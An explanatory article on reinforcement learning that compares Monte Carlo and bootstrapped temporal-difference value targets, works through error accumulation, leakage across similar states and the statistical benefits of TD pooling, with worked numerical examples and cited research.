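# Learning Values With and Without Bootstrapping: How Temporal-Difference Errors Spread

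## What is a bootstrapped value target, and what is the alternative?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. A chess program can use one to judge positions, and a robot controller to compare movements.

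A learner can train such a prediction by waiting, adding up the rewards that follow, and fitting the prediction to the sum. Methods that do this are called Monte Carlo methods. Alternatively, the learner can wait only one step and fit its prediction to the reward it has just received plus its current prediction for the situation it has reached. This is called bootstrapping, and temporal-difference (TD) learning is the family of methods that depends on it.

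### States, returns and values

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of a manager who maintains a bus engine. Each period, the manager observes the state, which is whether the engine has low or high mileage, and takes an action, which is to keep the engine or replace it. Keeping a low-mileage engine brings a reward of 1, and with probability one half the engine has high mileage in the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine brings a reward of 0.2 and leaves its mileage high. Replacing the engine brings a reward of −0.5 and always leads to low mileage. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, actions and rewards, and an episode is a trajectory that ends, as a game does.

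The return from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the figure Rawat uses for the engine, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends.

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows policy π. The function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. Q is more convenient for choosing actions because the agent can compare the Q-values of the available actions.

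The return has a useful property: it equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking expectations gives the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s:

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) Vπ(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching it. A state's value is the reward expected now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The best policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage, which gives the two states values of 5.3448 and 4.3103. At high mileage, the equation gives −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.3448 = 4.3103. Keeping the worn engine for one more period and following the best policy after that has a Q-value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.3103 = 4.0793, so replacing it is slightly better.

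Anyone who knows the probabilities and rewards can solve these equations directly. A reinforcement learner usually lacks this information and must estimate values from sampled transitions, each a record of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

### One regression, two targets

From here on, V and Q without a policy attached are the learner's estimates. Monte Carlo and one-step TD both move a state's estimate a fraction α (the learning rate) of the way toward a target, and differ only in the target they use.

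| | Monte Carlo | One-step TD |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Gₜ | rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) |
| Update | V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(sₜ)] | V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] |
| When the target is available | After the episode ends | After one step |

If a step ends the episode, the value of the next state is zero, so the TD target is just the reward.

With few states, the learner can store one value per state in a table. Otherwise it needs function approximation, in which all the values share parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Each update is then a gradient step on the squared difference between target and estimate, with the target held constant. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) presents both methods this way, as regressions for a "critic", a value network that helps train a policy.

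The bracketed quantity in the TD update is the TD error. It can be nonzero on individual transitions even when the value estimates are exactly right, as when the manager keeps a low-mileage engine. If the engine stays at low mileage, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.3448 = 5.8103; if it moves to high mileage, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.3103 = 4.8793. The TD errors are +0.4655 and −0.4655, which cancel on average. The TD error averaged over possible transitions is the Bellman residual, the gap between a value estimate and its expected one-step target. The value error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. A learner can compute TD errors from its data but not value errors, because it does not have the true values.

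Monte Carlo targets average to a policy's true value when they come from trajectories that followed that policy. If the next state's value is exact, TD targets have the same expectation and differ only in variance. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes this point about predicting whether a robot will succeed. During training, the next state's value is rarely exact, and its error carries over into the TD target.

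Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program already used bootstrapping, adjusting its evaluation of one position using its evaluation of the next. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, was the first to study the method on its own. Sutton proved that it converges in special cases and noted that its simplest form is ordinary supervised learning with the final outcome replaced by the next prediction. In Sutton's example, a weather forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 50%, and on Tuesday that it is 75%. A temporal-difference (TD) learner raises the Monday forecast on Tuesday, without waiting to see whether it rains.

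### Why the bootstrapped target moves

A Monte Carlo target is computed from the recorded rewards, so it stays the same once the episode is over. A bootstrapped target also depends on the current value estimates, so the same recorded transition can produce different targets as training continues. For example, if the reward is 1, the estimate for the next state is 4, and γ = 0.9, the target is 4.6. If training later raises that estimate to 5, the target becomes 5.5.

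When values are stored in a table, updating one state's value doesn't change the others. In a neural network, raising the estimate for one state often raises the estimate for the next state too, because the two states tend to look alike. The target then moves with the prediction being fitted to it. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a reason why training with a single network can diverge.

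The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the value network whose only job is to compute targets. DQN, the algorithm with which Mnih and colleagues trained a neural network to play Atari games in 2015, made this standard. The copy stays frozen while the main network trains, and at intervals the algorithm overwrites it with the main network's current parameters. A common variant blends in a little of the main network after every update, as *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) does for an economic model:

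θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

Here θ is the main network's parameters, θ⁻ is the copy's parameters, and τ is a number between 0 and 1. If τ were 0.005 and the main network did not change, the copy would need about 138 updates to move halfway to the main network's parameters.

A target network makes the regression steadier for a while, but the targets are still bootstrapped because they contain slightly older versions of the learner's own estimates. An error in the main network reaches the targets as soon as the target network is updated to match it.

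### Whose value does the target estimate?

With Q-values, a bootstrapped target has to include a value for some action in the next state, and the choice of that action determines which policy the learner is evaluating. Call the policy that collected the data the behavior policy; it may be a mixture of several. Three choices are common:

- **The action in the data.** The target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the behavior policy took next. This is SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It estimates the value of the behavior policy.
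- **The actions of another policy.** The target is r + γ Σₐ π(a|s′)Q(s′, a), which averages over what some policy π would do in the next state, whatever the data show. It estimates the value of π.
- **The best-looking action.** The target is r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a). This is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. It aims at the value of the best possible policy.

The targets can differ widely even on identical data. Suppose a manager keeps a low-mileage engine, receives a reward of 1, and the engine moves to high mileage, where the current estimates are 2 for keeping it and 4 for replacing it. Suppose also that the manager in the data kept high-mileage engines three times out of four. SARSA's target is then 2.8 if the manager kept the engine next and 4.6 if the manager replaced it, for an average of 3.25. The target for a policy that keeps or replaces with equal probability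 is 3.7. Q-learning always uses 4.6, because it takes the higher estimate.

On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, while off-policy learning estimates the value of a different policy, as Q-learning usually does. Offline learning uses a fixed dataset that the learner can't add to, such as a hospital's treatment records or a collection of old robot runs. Off-policy and offline learning often occur together, but neither implies the other. A Q-learning agent that makes occasional random moves to explore is off-policy because it estimates the value of a policy without those moves, but it isn't offline because it keeps collecting new data. SARSA run on a fixed log is offline but on-policy because it estimates the value of whatever policy produced the log.

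Monte Carlo targets don't allow this choice of next action. A logged return reflects every later action the behavior policy took, so plain regression on it estimates that policy's value. To estimate another policy's value from the same returns, we have to reweight them by how much more or less likely the other policy would have been to take the same actions.

### Between one step and the whole episode

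A learner can also count several real rewards before it turns to an estimate. The n-step target is

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the one-step TD target. Once n reaches the end of the episode, the target no longer contains an estimate and becomes the Monte Carlo target. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) treats bootstrapping as a matter of degree, from the most at n = 1 to none at infinite n.

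TD(λ), which Sutton also introduced in 1988, uses a weighted average of all the n-step targets. The weights are 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, for a λ (lambda) between 0 and 1, and the full return gets whatever weight remains at the end of the episode. At λ = 0.5, in a long episode, the one-step target gets half the weight, the two-step target a quarter and the three-step target an eighth. Setting λ = 0 gives one-step TD, and λ = 1 gives Monte Carlo. In practice, the algorithm can avoid storing all these targets by keeping a fading record of recently visited states, known as an eligibility trace, and applying each new TD error to those states in proportion to their remaining traces.

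### A chain of five states

This example has five states in a row, s₁ to s₅. Each state has one action, which leads to the next state or, from s₅, ends the episode. The last step gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the true values from s₁ to s₅ are 0.6561, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The learner stores its estimates in a table, and they all start at zero. The learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. One sweep goes through the five transitions in the order they happened.

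| | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) | V(s₄) | V(s₅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-step TD, sweep 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-step TD, sweep 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One-step TD, sweep 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One-step TD, sweep 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| One-step TD, sweep 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, sweep 1 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

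In the first TD sweep, only s₅ has a nonzero target, because only its transition contains a reward. In the second, the target for s₄ is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the target for s₃ is still zero because the sweep updates s₃ before s₄. Reward information therefore moves back one state per sweep and takes five sweeps to reach s₁. The horizon, the number of steps over which this information must travel, is five. Monte Carlo computes the return from every state in the finished episode, so all five values are correct after one sweep.

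During the first four sweeps, the TD error at s₁ is zero because the estimate for s₁ agrees with the estimate for s₂, even though both estimates are wrong.

A smaller learning rate widens the gap between one-step TD and Monte Carlo. With α = 0.5, one-step TD raises V(s₁) to only 0.02 after five sweeps, because the reward is halved at each of the five updates it takes to reach s₁. Monte Carlo reaches 0.33 after one sweep and 0.64 after five. Two-step targets and TD(λ) fall between the two. With α back at 1, two-step targets take three sweeps to reach s₁, and TD(λ) with λ = 0.9, updating at the end of the episode, brings V(s₁) to 0.43 in the first sweep.

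The order of the updates also matters. A learner that swept backward from s₅ to s₁ would get every value right in a single pass, even with one-step targets. Deep reinforcement learning systems mostly draw transitions at random from a large store, so they lose this advantage. A target network adds more delay. If the algorithm refreshes it only once every 100 sweeps, the reward moves back one state per refresh, and V(s₁) stays at zero until sweep 401.

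## How does an error at one state reach other states?

In the five-state example, the estimate for s₁ stayed wrong for four sweeps because its target used an incorrect estimate for s₂. Bootstrapping spreads errors backward in this way, from a state to the states that lead to it. With function approximation, errors also spread between states that look alike. A network may give one state the wrong value because it resembles another, and bootstrapping then spreads that error to earlier states that resemble neither.

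### Backward along a trajectory

Take a chain of states in which every step is certain and the value at the end is known. Let eₜ be the Bellman residual at step t, written here as estimate minus target, and let εₜ be the value error:

eₜ = V(sₜ) − [rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)]

εₜ = V(sₜ) − Vπ(sₜ)

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, Vπ(sₜ) = rₜ + γVπ(sₜ₊₁). Writing each estimate as the true value plus its error cancels the reward and the true values, which leaves eₜ = εₜ − γεₜ₊₁, or

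εₜ = eₜ + γεₜ₊₁

A state's value error is therefore its own residual plus the discounted value error of the next state. The same equation applies to the next state, and to the one after that. Substituting repeatedly until the end of the chain, where the error is zero, gives

εₜ = eₜ + γeₜ₊₁ + γ²eₜ₊₂ + …

In the five-state example, the estimates after two TD sweeps were 0, 0, 0, 0.9 and 1. Only s₃ has a nonzero residual, 0 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81. This residual contributes 0.9² × (−0.81) = −0.6561 to the value error at s₁, two steps earlier, and accounts for all of the error there. If transitions are random, the identity holds on average, so the value error is the expected discounted sum of the residuals at the states the policy goes on to visit.

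Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive this identity and note that it holds "for any critic at any point in training". That includes a critic trained on Monte Carlo targets. But Monte Carlo returns average to the true value, so a Monte Carlo loss directly penalizes the value error at each state. A TD loss instead penalizes each residual individually, without separately limiting their sum.

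Suppose two critics estimate values on a chain of 1,000 steps without discounting. The Monte Carlo critic has an independent random value error of about 0.1 at each state. Each of its TD errors is the difference between two neighboring value errors, so its TD errors are typically about 0.14. The TD critic has independent TD errors of about 0.1. These are smaller, but its value error at the start of the chain is typically 3.2, compared with 0.1 for the Monte Carlo critic. The Monte Carlo critic's TD errors cancel when summed along the chain because a value error that raises the TD error at one state lowers the TD error at the previous state by the same amount.

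Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, found a similar mismatch on a long chain, where learners with similar TD errors had very different value errors.

### When residuals cancel and when they add up

The effect of the residuals depends on whether they have the same sign. The table gives the typical value error at the start of a 1,000-step chain when every residual is about 0.1 in size.

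| Discount factor | Independent residuals | Residuals of the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.1 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 10 |

Independent residuals partly cancel. Without discounting, their variances add up to 1,000 × 0.1² = 10, so the typical error is √10, or about 3.2. If the residuals all have the same sign, they add up to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Making the chain four times as long would double the error from independent residuals and quadruple the error from residuals of the same sign.

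Discounting limits both sums because distant residuals count for less. At γ = 0.99, the weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on never add up to more than 100, however long the chain is, so same-sign residuals of 0.1 can't produce an error above 10. The squares of the weights add up to at most about 50, so independent residuals of the same size typically produce an error of no more than about 0.1 × √50, or 0.7.

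Discounting doesn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate relative to the true values. If every step has a reward of −1, the true value at the start is −1,000 without discounting and about −100 at γ = 0.99. The same-sign error is 10% of the value in both cases. A lower discount factor also changes the problem, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away has almost no weight. In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park suggests that accumulating errors are the main reason practitioners almost never use discount factors above 0.999.

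In their main model, Xu and colleagues assume that the residuals average zero, are only weakly correlated, and don't get larger as the chain gets longer. The square-root growth follows from these assumptions, and they give an example where it fails. If all rewards are negative and the critic's estimates are slightly too close to zero, every residual is positive.

A very small bias of this kind can cause a large error. Suppose each reward is −1, there is no discounting, and every fit returns its target divided by 1.001, which is about 0.1% too close to zero. For the start of a 1,000-step chain, where the true value is −1,000, one-step TD converges to about −632, because the shrinkage applies again at every step, like an extra discount factor of about 0.999. A Monte Carlo fit with the same flaw gives about −999, because the shrinkage applies only once.

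Q-learning has another source of one-sided errors because its targets use the highest of several estimates, which is often too high by chance. Jeon and Lee (2026) warn in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that repeated backups (updates from bootstrapped targets) can turn such small local errors into large ones.

For residuals of a given size, the total error is largest when they all have the same sign. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) states in a lemma that if information passes through D bootstrapped updates and each adds an error of at most ε, the total error is at most Dε. A real critic's total error can be much smaller when its residuals partly cancel.

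### Which errors disappear with more training?

A bootstrapped target can be wrong just because training is unfinished. Training can proceed in rounds, in which the learner computes a target for every state from its current estimates and then fits new estimates to those targets. If every target is an exact average over the possible next states and every fit is exact, each round multiplies the largest value error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, an initial error of 100 falls to at most 37 after 100 rounds, 0.7 after 500 and 0.004 after 1,000. On a chain that ends, such as the five-state example, the error reaches zero after as many rounds as the chain has steps.

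The order of training affects how long errors take to correct. Jeon and Lee note that most methods for goal-conditioned learning, in which an agent learns to reach any given goal, train on near and distant goals in no particular order. An estimate for a distant goal may then bootstrap from still-inaccurate estimates for nearer goals. Training on the nearer goals first avoids some of these wasted updates, but exact backups would eventually correct the errors in any order.

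Real fits are rarely exact, and each one can add an error of its own. The value error after K rounds is then at most

γᴷ × (initial error) + the sum over all rounds of γᵐ × (error added by that round's fit)

where m is the number of rounds since that fit. If every fit adds 0.1 in the same direction at every state, the added errors total 6.3 after 100 rounds and 9.9 after 500, and then level off at 10. More rounds can't bring the total below that, because new errors replace the old ones as they fade.

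*Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) proves a bound of this form for Q-learning, building on a 2007 result by Rémi Munos. In *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) point out that under such a bound, errors in late rounds matter most, because the effect of early ones decays exponentially. At γ = 0.99, an error from 100 rounds ago keeps 37% of its original size, and one from 500 rounds ago keeps less than 1%.

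Rawat divides the error of such fitted methods into three parts, each of which needs a different remedy:

- **Initialization error** is what remains of the starting estimates. More rounds remove it.
- **Estimation error** comes from having a limited sample. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples per round, so halving it takes four times as much data.
- **Approximation error** arises when the chosen function can't represent the values. Neither more rounds nor more data remove it, so the learner needs a better function or a better description of the states.

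Once the estimates stop changing, the error that each fit adds equals the Bellman residual, so the limit of 10 here matches the same-sign figure in the table above. Xu and colleagues note that a table trained to exact convergence on a deterministic chain has no residuals left to accumulate. Function approximation, incomplete optimization and the delay of a target network can each leave residuals. The delay stops mattering when the estimates settle, but an error that the network can't avoid keeps feeding into other states' targets.

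### Sideways through function approximation

Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) named one way errors spread between states "leakage propagation" in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. Their agent moved at random through two-dimensional maps with walls and small circular areas that gave a reward of 30. The value network received only the agent's x and y coordinates. The researchers collected 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps and trained the same kind of network on Monte Carlo and TD targets, with γ = 0.99. To measure the true values, they simulated 1,000 further trajectories from each point on a grid.

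One map had two completely separate rooms, with a reward only in the lower one, so the true value was zero everywhere in the upper room. Both networks made errors near the wall, where the value jumps but the coordinates hardly change. The Monte Carlo errors stayed in a narrow band beside the wall, but the TD errors spread much further, so TD overestimated values across the upper room and seemed to underestimate them in the lower one. In an S-shaped map, errors spread through the walls on both sides of the middle corridor, so TD overestimated the values there, which should have been near zero.

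The mechanism needs only three places: A, on the rewarding side of the wall; B, just across the wall from A; and C, deep in the room without a reward. The network overestimates B's value because B's coordinates are close to A's. Some trajectories lead from C to B, so C's TD target includes the inflated estimate for B. The Monte Carlo target for C contains only the rewards that followed, which were zero. Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues (2019) give this explanation in *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* and note that C can be arbitrarily far from B.

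The data in the 2018 experiment came from the policy whose value the networks were learning, so off-policy learning was not a factor. Training didn't diverge either, but TD converged to a worse solution than Monte Carlo did.

Leakage depends on similar-looking states having very different values. The value often drops suddenly after an agent collects a large reward, but this doesn't cause leakage if the observations before and after the reward look different enough for the network to tell them apart.

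The effect also varies between tasks. In their 2019 follow-up, Penedones and colleagues tested several maps and found that Monte Carlo was more accurate than TD on most of them when there was plenty of data, but in four Atari games TD did well with every amount of data they tried. The walled rooms were designed to make leakage easy to see, so they show that it can occur but not how common it is.

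### How far does the error leak?

Penedones and colleagues also calculated the leakage exactly for a simple random walk on the states 0, 1, 2 and so on. From any state s above 0, the agent moves to s + 1 with probability p and to s − 1 with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than one half. From 0 it always moves to 1. All rewards are zero, so every true value is zero.

Now suppose that the approximation always gives state 0 the value α, because it resembles a rewarding state on the other side of the wall. The learner is free to choose every other value. TD stops changing them when each one equals its average target:

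v(s) = γ[p v(s + 1) + q v(s − 1)]

To solve this, try v(s) = αrˢ, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor r with each step from the wall. Substituting and canceling common factors gives a quadratic equation:

pγr² − r + qγ = 0

It has two solutions. The larger is above 1, so the values would grow without limit along the corridor, which can't happen if the starting estimates are bounded. The smaller lies between 0 and 1, which leaves

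v(s) = αrˢ, with r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

With a 0.4 chance of stepping away from the wall, the fraction of the error that carries over from each state to the next, r, is 0.956 at γ = 0.99 and 0.734 at γ = 0.9. Ten steps out, about 64% of the error remains at γ = 0.99 and 5% at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, so does r, and the estimates throughout the corridor approach the wrong value α. Monte Carlo regression would give zero everywhere except at state 0, because every observed return is zero.

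The residual identity shows how one state can cause so much error. At γ = 0.99, the TD solution has a nonzero residual only at state 0, where it is α − 0.99 × 0.956α, or about 0.054α. The agent keeps drifting back to the wall, and each visit adds this residual to the discounted sum again. A residual of about 5% of α at one state therefore produces a value error of α at the wall and 0.64α ten steps away.

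The Monte Carlo solution has much larger residuals, α at state 0 and −0.594α at state 1. Its mean squared residual, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, is about 550 times that of the TD solution. But its mean squared value error is about five times smaller.

### What does TD minimize?

Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, identifies a loss that explains this behavior when the policy is reversible. A policy is reversible if, in the long run, the agent moves from any state s to any state s′ as often as from s′ to s. The random walk above satisfies this condition, and Penedones and colleagues observe that their random movement through rooms does too.

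For a reversible policy, the average TD update is a gradient step on

γD + (1 − γ)M

M is the mean squared value error, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. D, the squared Dirichlet norm, is half the average squared change in the value error from one state to the next. Monte Carlo regression minimizes only M. At γ = 0.99, TD gives M a weight of 1% and D a weight of 99%.

Adding the same amount to every estimate doesn't affect D. If every estimate is too high by 10, M is 100 but the TD loss is only 0.01 × 100 = 1. By contrast, a sharp change in the error between neighboring states adds a lot to the TD loss. The table below compares three patterns of error in the corridor, with p = 0.4 and γ = 0.99.

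| Pattern of error | Mean squared value error (M) | TD loss |
|---|---|---|
| α at the wall, zero elsewhere | 0.167α² | 0.167α² |
| Leaking, αrˢ | 0.815α² | 0.0090α² |
| α everywhere | α² | 0.0100α² |

Keeping the error at the wall gives the best value estimates but by far the highest TD loss. The leaking pattern has the lowest loss, slightly lower than that of an error covering the whole corridor. Leakage is therefore part of the solution that minimizes TD loss, so longer training won't remove it.

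The proof turns on what a TD update leaves out. On average, the TD error at a state s is

γ × (average value error at the next state) − (value error at s)

We can split this into two parts:

−γ × [ε(s) − average ε(s′)] − (1 − γ) × ε(s)

The second part reduces the value error at s and gives the gradient of M. The first part moves the error at s closer to the error at the next state, s′. It gives only half the gradient of D, because D depends on the estimates at both s and s′, and TD treats the estimate at s′ as fixed. But under a reversible policy, the transition from s′ to s is equally common. When the agent makes that transition, TD adjusts the estimate at s′, which supplies the other half of the gradient.

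Reversibility requires that the agent be able to undo every move, which rules out the five-state chain and any task with irreversible actions. Ollivier considers the result relevant mainly to navigation problems, where the agent chooses among neighboring places and can always go back.

Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, analyze linear function approximation, where each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features, without requiring the condition. The average TD update may then not be the gradient of any function, but they show that it still makes as much progress toward TD's final solution as a gradient step on a loss of the same form would. Their loss measures errors from that final solution, whereas Ollivier's measures them from the true values. Their result therefore helps explain why TD converges, but not how accurate the final solution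 is.

*On the Performance of Temporal Difference Learning With Neural Networks* (Tian, Paschalidis and Olshevsky, 2023) extends the analysis to neural networks, again without requiring reversibility. It assumes that the data come from the policy being evaluated, the network uses smooth activation functions, and its parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. Under these assumptions, TD comes close to the best approximation available within that distance, and a wider network comes closer.

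Their guarantee uses the same mixture of D and M, so it does not rule out leakage. The mean squared value error can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times as large as the mixture, or 100 times at γ = 0.99. In the corridor, the leaking pattern's mean squared value error is about 91 times its TD loss, close to that limit.

### Why a better representation reduces leakage

If leakage begins where a network confuses the two sides of a wall, representing the states in a way that separates the two sides should reduce it. Penedones and colleagues tested this by splitting the value network into two stages. The first stage turned the coordinates into a new pair of numbers, and the second estimated the value from that pair. The researchers fixed the first stage before training the second.

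The experiment began with a hand-designed transformation that used knowledge of the S-shaped map to separate its corridors. TD then learned sharp changes of value at the walls, and its mean squared value error fell greatly. The targets were still bootstrapped, but the network no longer had to make the initial error at the wall, so bootstrapping had much less error to spread.

A learner could build the next two representations from the trajectories, without seeing the rewards or the map. One came from a classifier trained to predict how many steps apart two states were. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in space but many steps apart, so separating them would help the classifier make accurate predictions. Value estimates that used this representation tended to be more accurate, but the gain was smaller than with the hand-designed version.

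The other used successor features, which predict the discounted sum of chosen features along the agent's future path. The features were the agent's x and y coordinates, so the prediction described where the agent was likely to go. A wall stops an agent just above it from moving down and an agent just below it from moving up, so their predicted futures differ even when their positions almost coincide. Using successor features also reduced TD's value error significantly.

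Both methods worked in a space with only two coordinates. The researchers do not claim that the methods would carry over directly to complex observations such as images, where the new representation might discard something the value depends on. Like values, successor features are predictions about the future, so a learner can train them with either Monte Carlo or TD targets. Penedones and colleagues found it crucial to use Monte Carlo targets, because features learned by TD would suffer from the same leakage they were meant to prevent.

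## When is the bootstrapped estimate the better one?

TD did worse than Monte Carlo in the walled rooms, but it has the advantage of less variable targets. A one-step TD target depends on the chance events of only one step, whereas a Monte Carlo target depends on those of every later step.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps left, each with a reward of +1 or −1 at random, and there is no discounting. The return then has a standard deviation of 10, while the TD target has a standard deviation of 1 if the estimate for the next state is exact. But if that estimate is 3 too high, the TD targets are also 3 too high on average, and more samples from the same state won't remove this error. The error is bias, and the scatter of the targets is variance. When the data come from the policy under evaluation, choosing a target is mostly a tradeoff between bias and variance.

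### The eight-episode example

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that is small enough to work by hand. A learner observes eight episodes, without discounting:

- One episode starts in state A, moves to state B with a reward of 0, and ends with a reward of 0.
- Six episodes start in B and end with a reward of 1.
- One episode starts in B and ends with a reward of 0.

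The learner goes through these episodes repeatedly until its estimates settle. Both methods give B a value of 3/4, because six of the eight visits to B earned a reward of 1. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, the only return observed from A. TD gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B with no reward on the way.

Monte Carlo fits the existing data from A perfectly, but TD should predict new data better if the process is Markov, meaning that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. New episodes from A then have the same chance of a reward as episodes from B. If that chance is 3/4, Monte Carlo's prediction of 0 has an expected squared error of 0.75 on a new episode from A, compared with about 0.19 for TD's prediction of 3/4.

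TD would usually do better even if the eight episodes had turned out differently. Monte Carlo's estimate for A depends on a single outcome, which has a variance of 0.1875. TD's estimate uses the average of all eight outcomes from B, which has a variance of 0.0234, one eighth as much.

In general, TD trained to convergence on a fixed batch gives the values that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. Monte Carlo gives the values with the smallest squared error on the observed returns. Sutton and Barto compared the two methods on a five-state random walk, retraining on all the data after each new episode. Averaged over 100 runs, TD was consistently more accurate.

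A learner can remove some of the chance variation that remains in the observed frequencies. Suppose a policy chooses equally between two actions, one worth 10 and the other worth 0, but took the first in seven of ten recorded visits. TD would value the state at 7 instead of its true value of 5. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) corrects this by reweighting the updates to match the policy's actual probabilities, which reduced the error on three tasks.

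### Pooling data from trajectories that meet

TD did better in the eight-episode example because its estimate of A's value also drew on episodes that never visited A. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) calculate how much pooling data across episodes in this way helps when the learner stores values in a table.

One example is a company that tests 100 versions of a webpage. Visitors who click go to the same checkout page, where a few of them buy. Monte Carlo values each version by the fraction of its own visitors who bought. TD multiplies the version's click rate by the sale rate at checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions.

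Suppose each version has 1,000 visitors, 10% of visitors click, and 5% of those who click then buy something. The true value is 0.005 sales per visitor. Monte Carlo's typical error is about 0.0022, because each version makes only about five sales. TD's is about 0.0005, because it estimates the sale rate from about 10,000 checkout visits.

The size of the gain depends on how many of the trajectories that reach a later state s′ came through the state s that the learner is valuing:

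C(s, s′) = (expected visits to s′ after a visit to s) / (expected visits to s′)

The inverse trajectory pooling coefficient, C(s), is a weighted average of C(s, s′) over the states s′ that can follow s, including s itself. The weight of each s′ is proportional to the expected number of visits to it from s, multiplied by the variance of the sum of the reward and the next state's true value. States that the agent reaches often and whose outcomes are unpredictable therefore get the most weight.

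Cheikhi and Russo prove that, as the number of trajectories grows, the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches the coefficient C(s). A small coefficient means a lot of pooling, and a coefficient of 1 means that TD has no advantage. If we treat the frequencies in the eight-episode example as the true ones, C(A) is 1/8, which matches the ratio of the variances. In the webpage example, the coefficient is about 0.055, so TD's mean squared error is about 1/18 of Monte Carlo's. The gain is less than a factor of 100 because TD still estimates each version's click rate from that version's own visitors.

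They also simulated a process with five states at each step, in which any state could lead to any state at the next step. With 2,000 trajectories of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's, as expected from the coefficient, since only about a fifth of the trajectories through a later state come from any one starting state. In another simulation, trajectories from different starting states met only after some time. The later they met, the smaller TD's advantage was, and when they met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates.

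### Why differences between values gain the most

An agent choosing between actions needs to know the difference between their values. Suppose a driver is comparing two routes that join the same highway after five minutes. A TD learner uses the same estimate of the time remaining from the highway for both routes. If that estimate is 20 minutes too high, both totals are too high by the same amount, and the difference between them is unaffected. Monte Carlo compares total times from separate trips, so traffic on the highway adds noise to the comparison.

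Cheikhi and Russo measure this effect by the crossing time, H(s, s′). It is the expected number of steps before trajectories from s and s′ have a state in common, when the trajectories are paired to make this happen as early as possible. The two trajectories don't have to visit the shared state at the same moment. With a large number n of trajectories, the mean squared error of TD's estimate of V(s) − V(s′) is at most about

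2σ²H(s, s′) / (np)

where σ² is the largest one-step variance at any state, and p is the probability that a trajectory visits s or s′, whichever is less likely. For Monte Carlo, if no trajectory visits both states, the error instead grows with the expected number of steps to the end of the episode.

In the simulation with five states per step, TD's mean squared error for the difference stayed constant as the episodes got longer, while Monte Carlo's grew in proportion to episode length. TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the difference, compared with about five times smaller for a single state's value.

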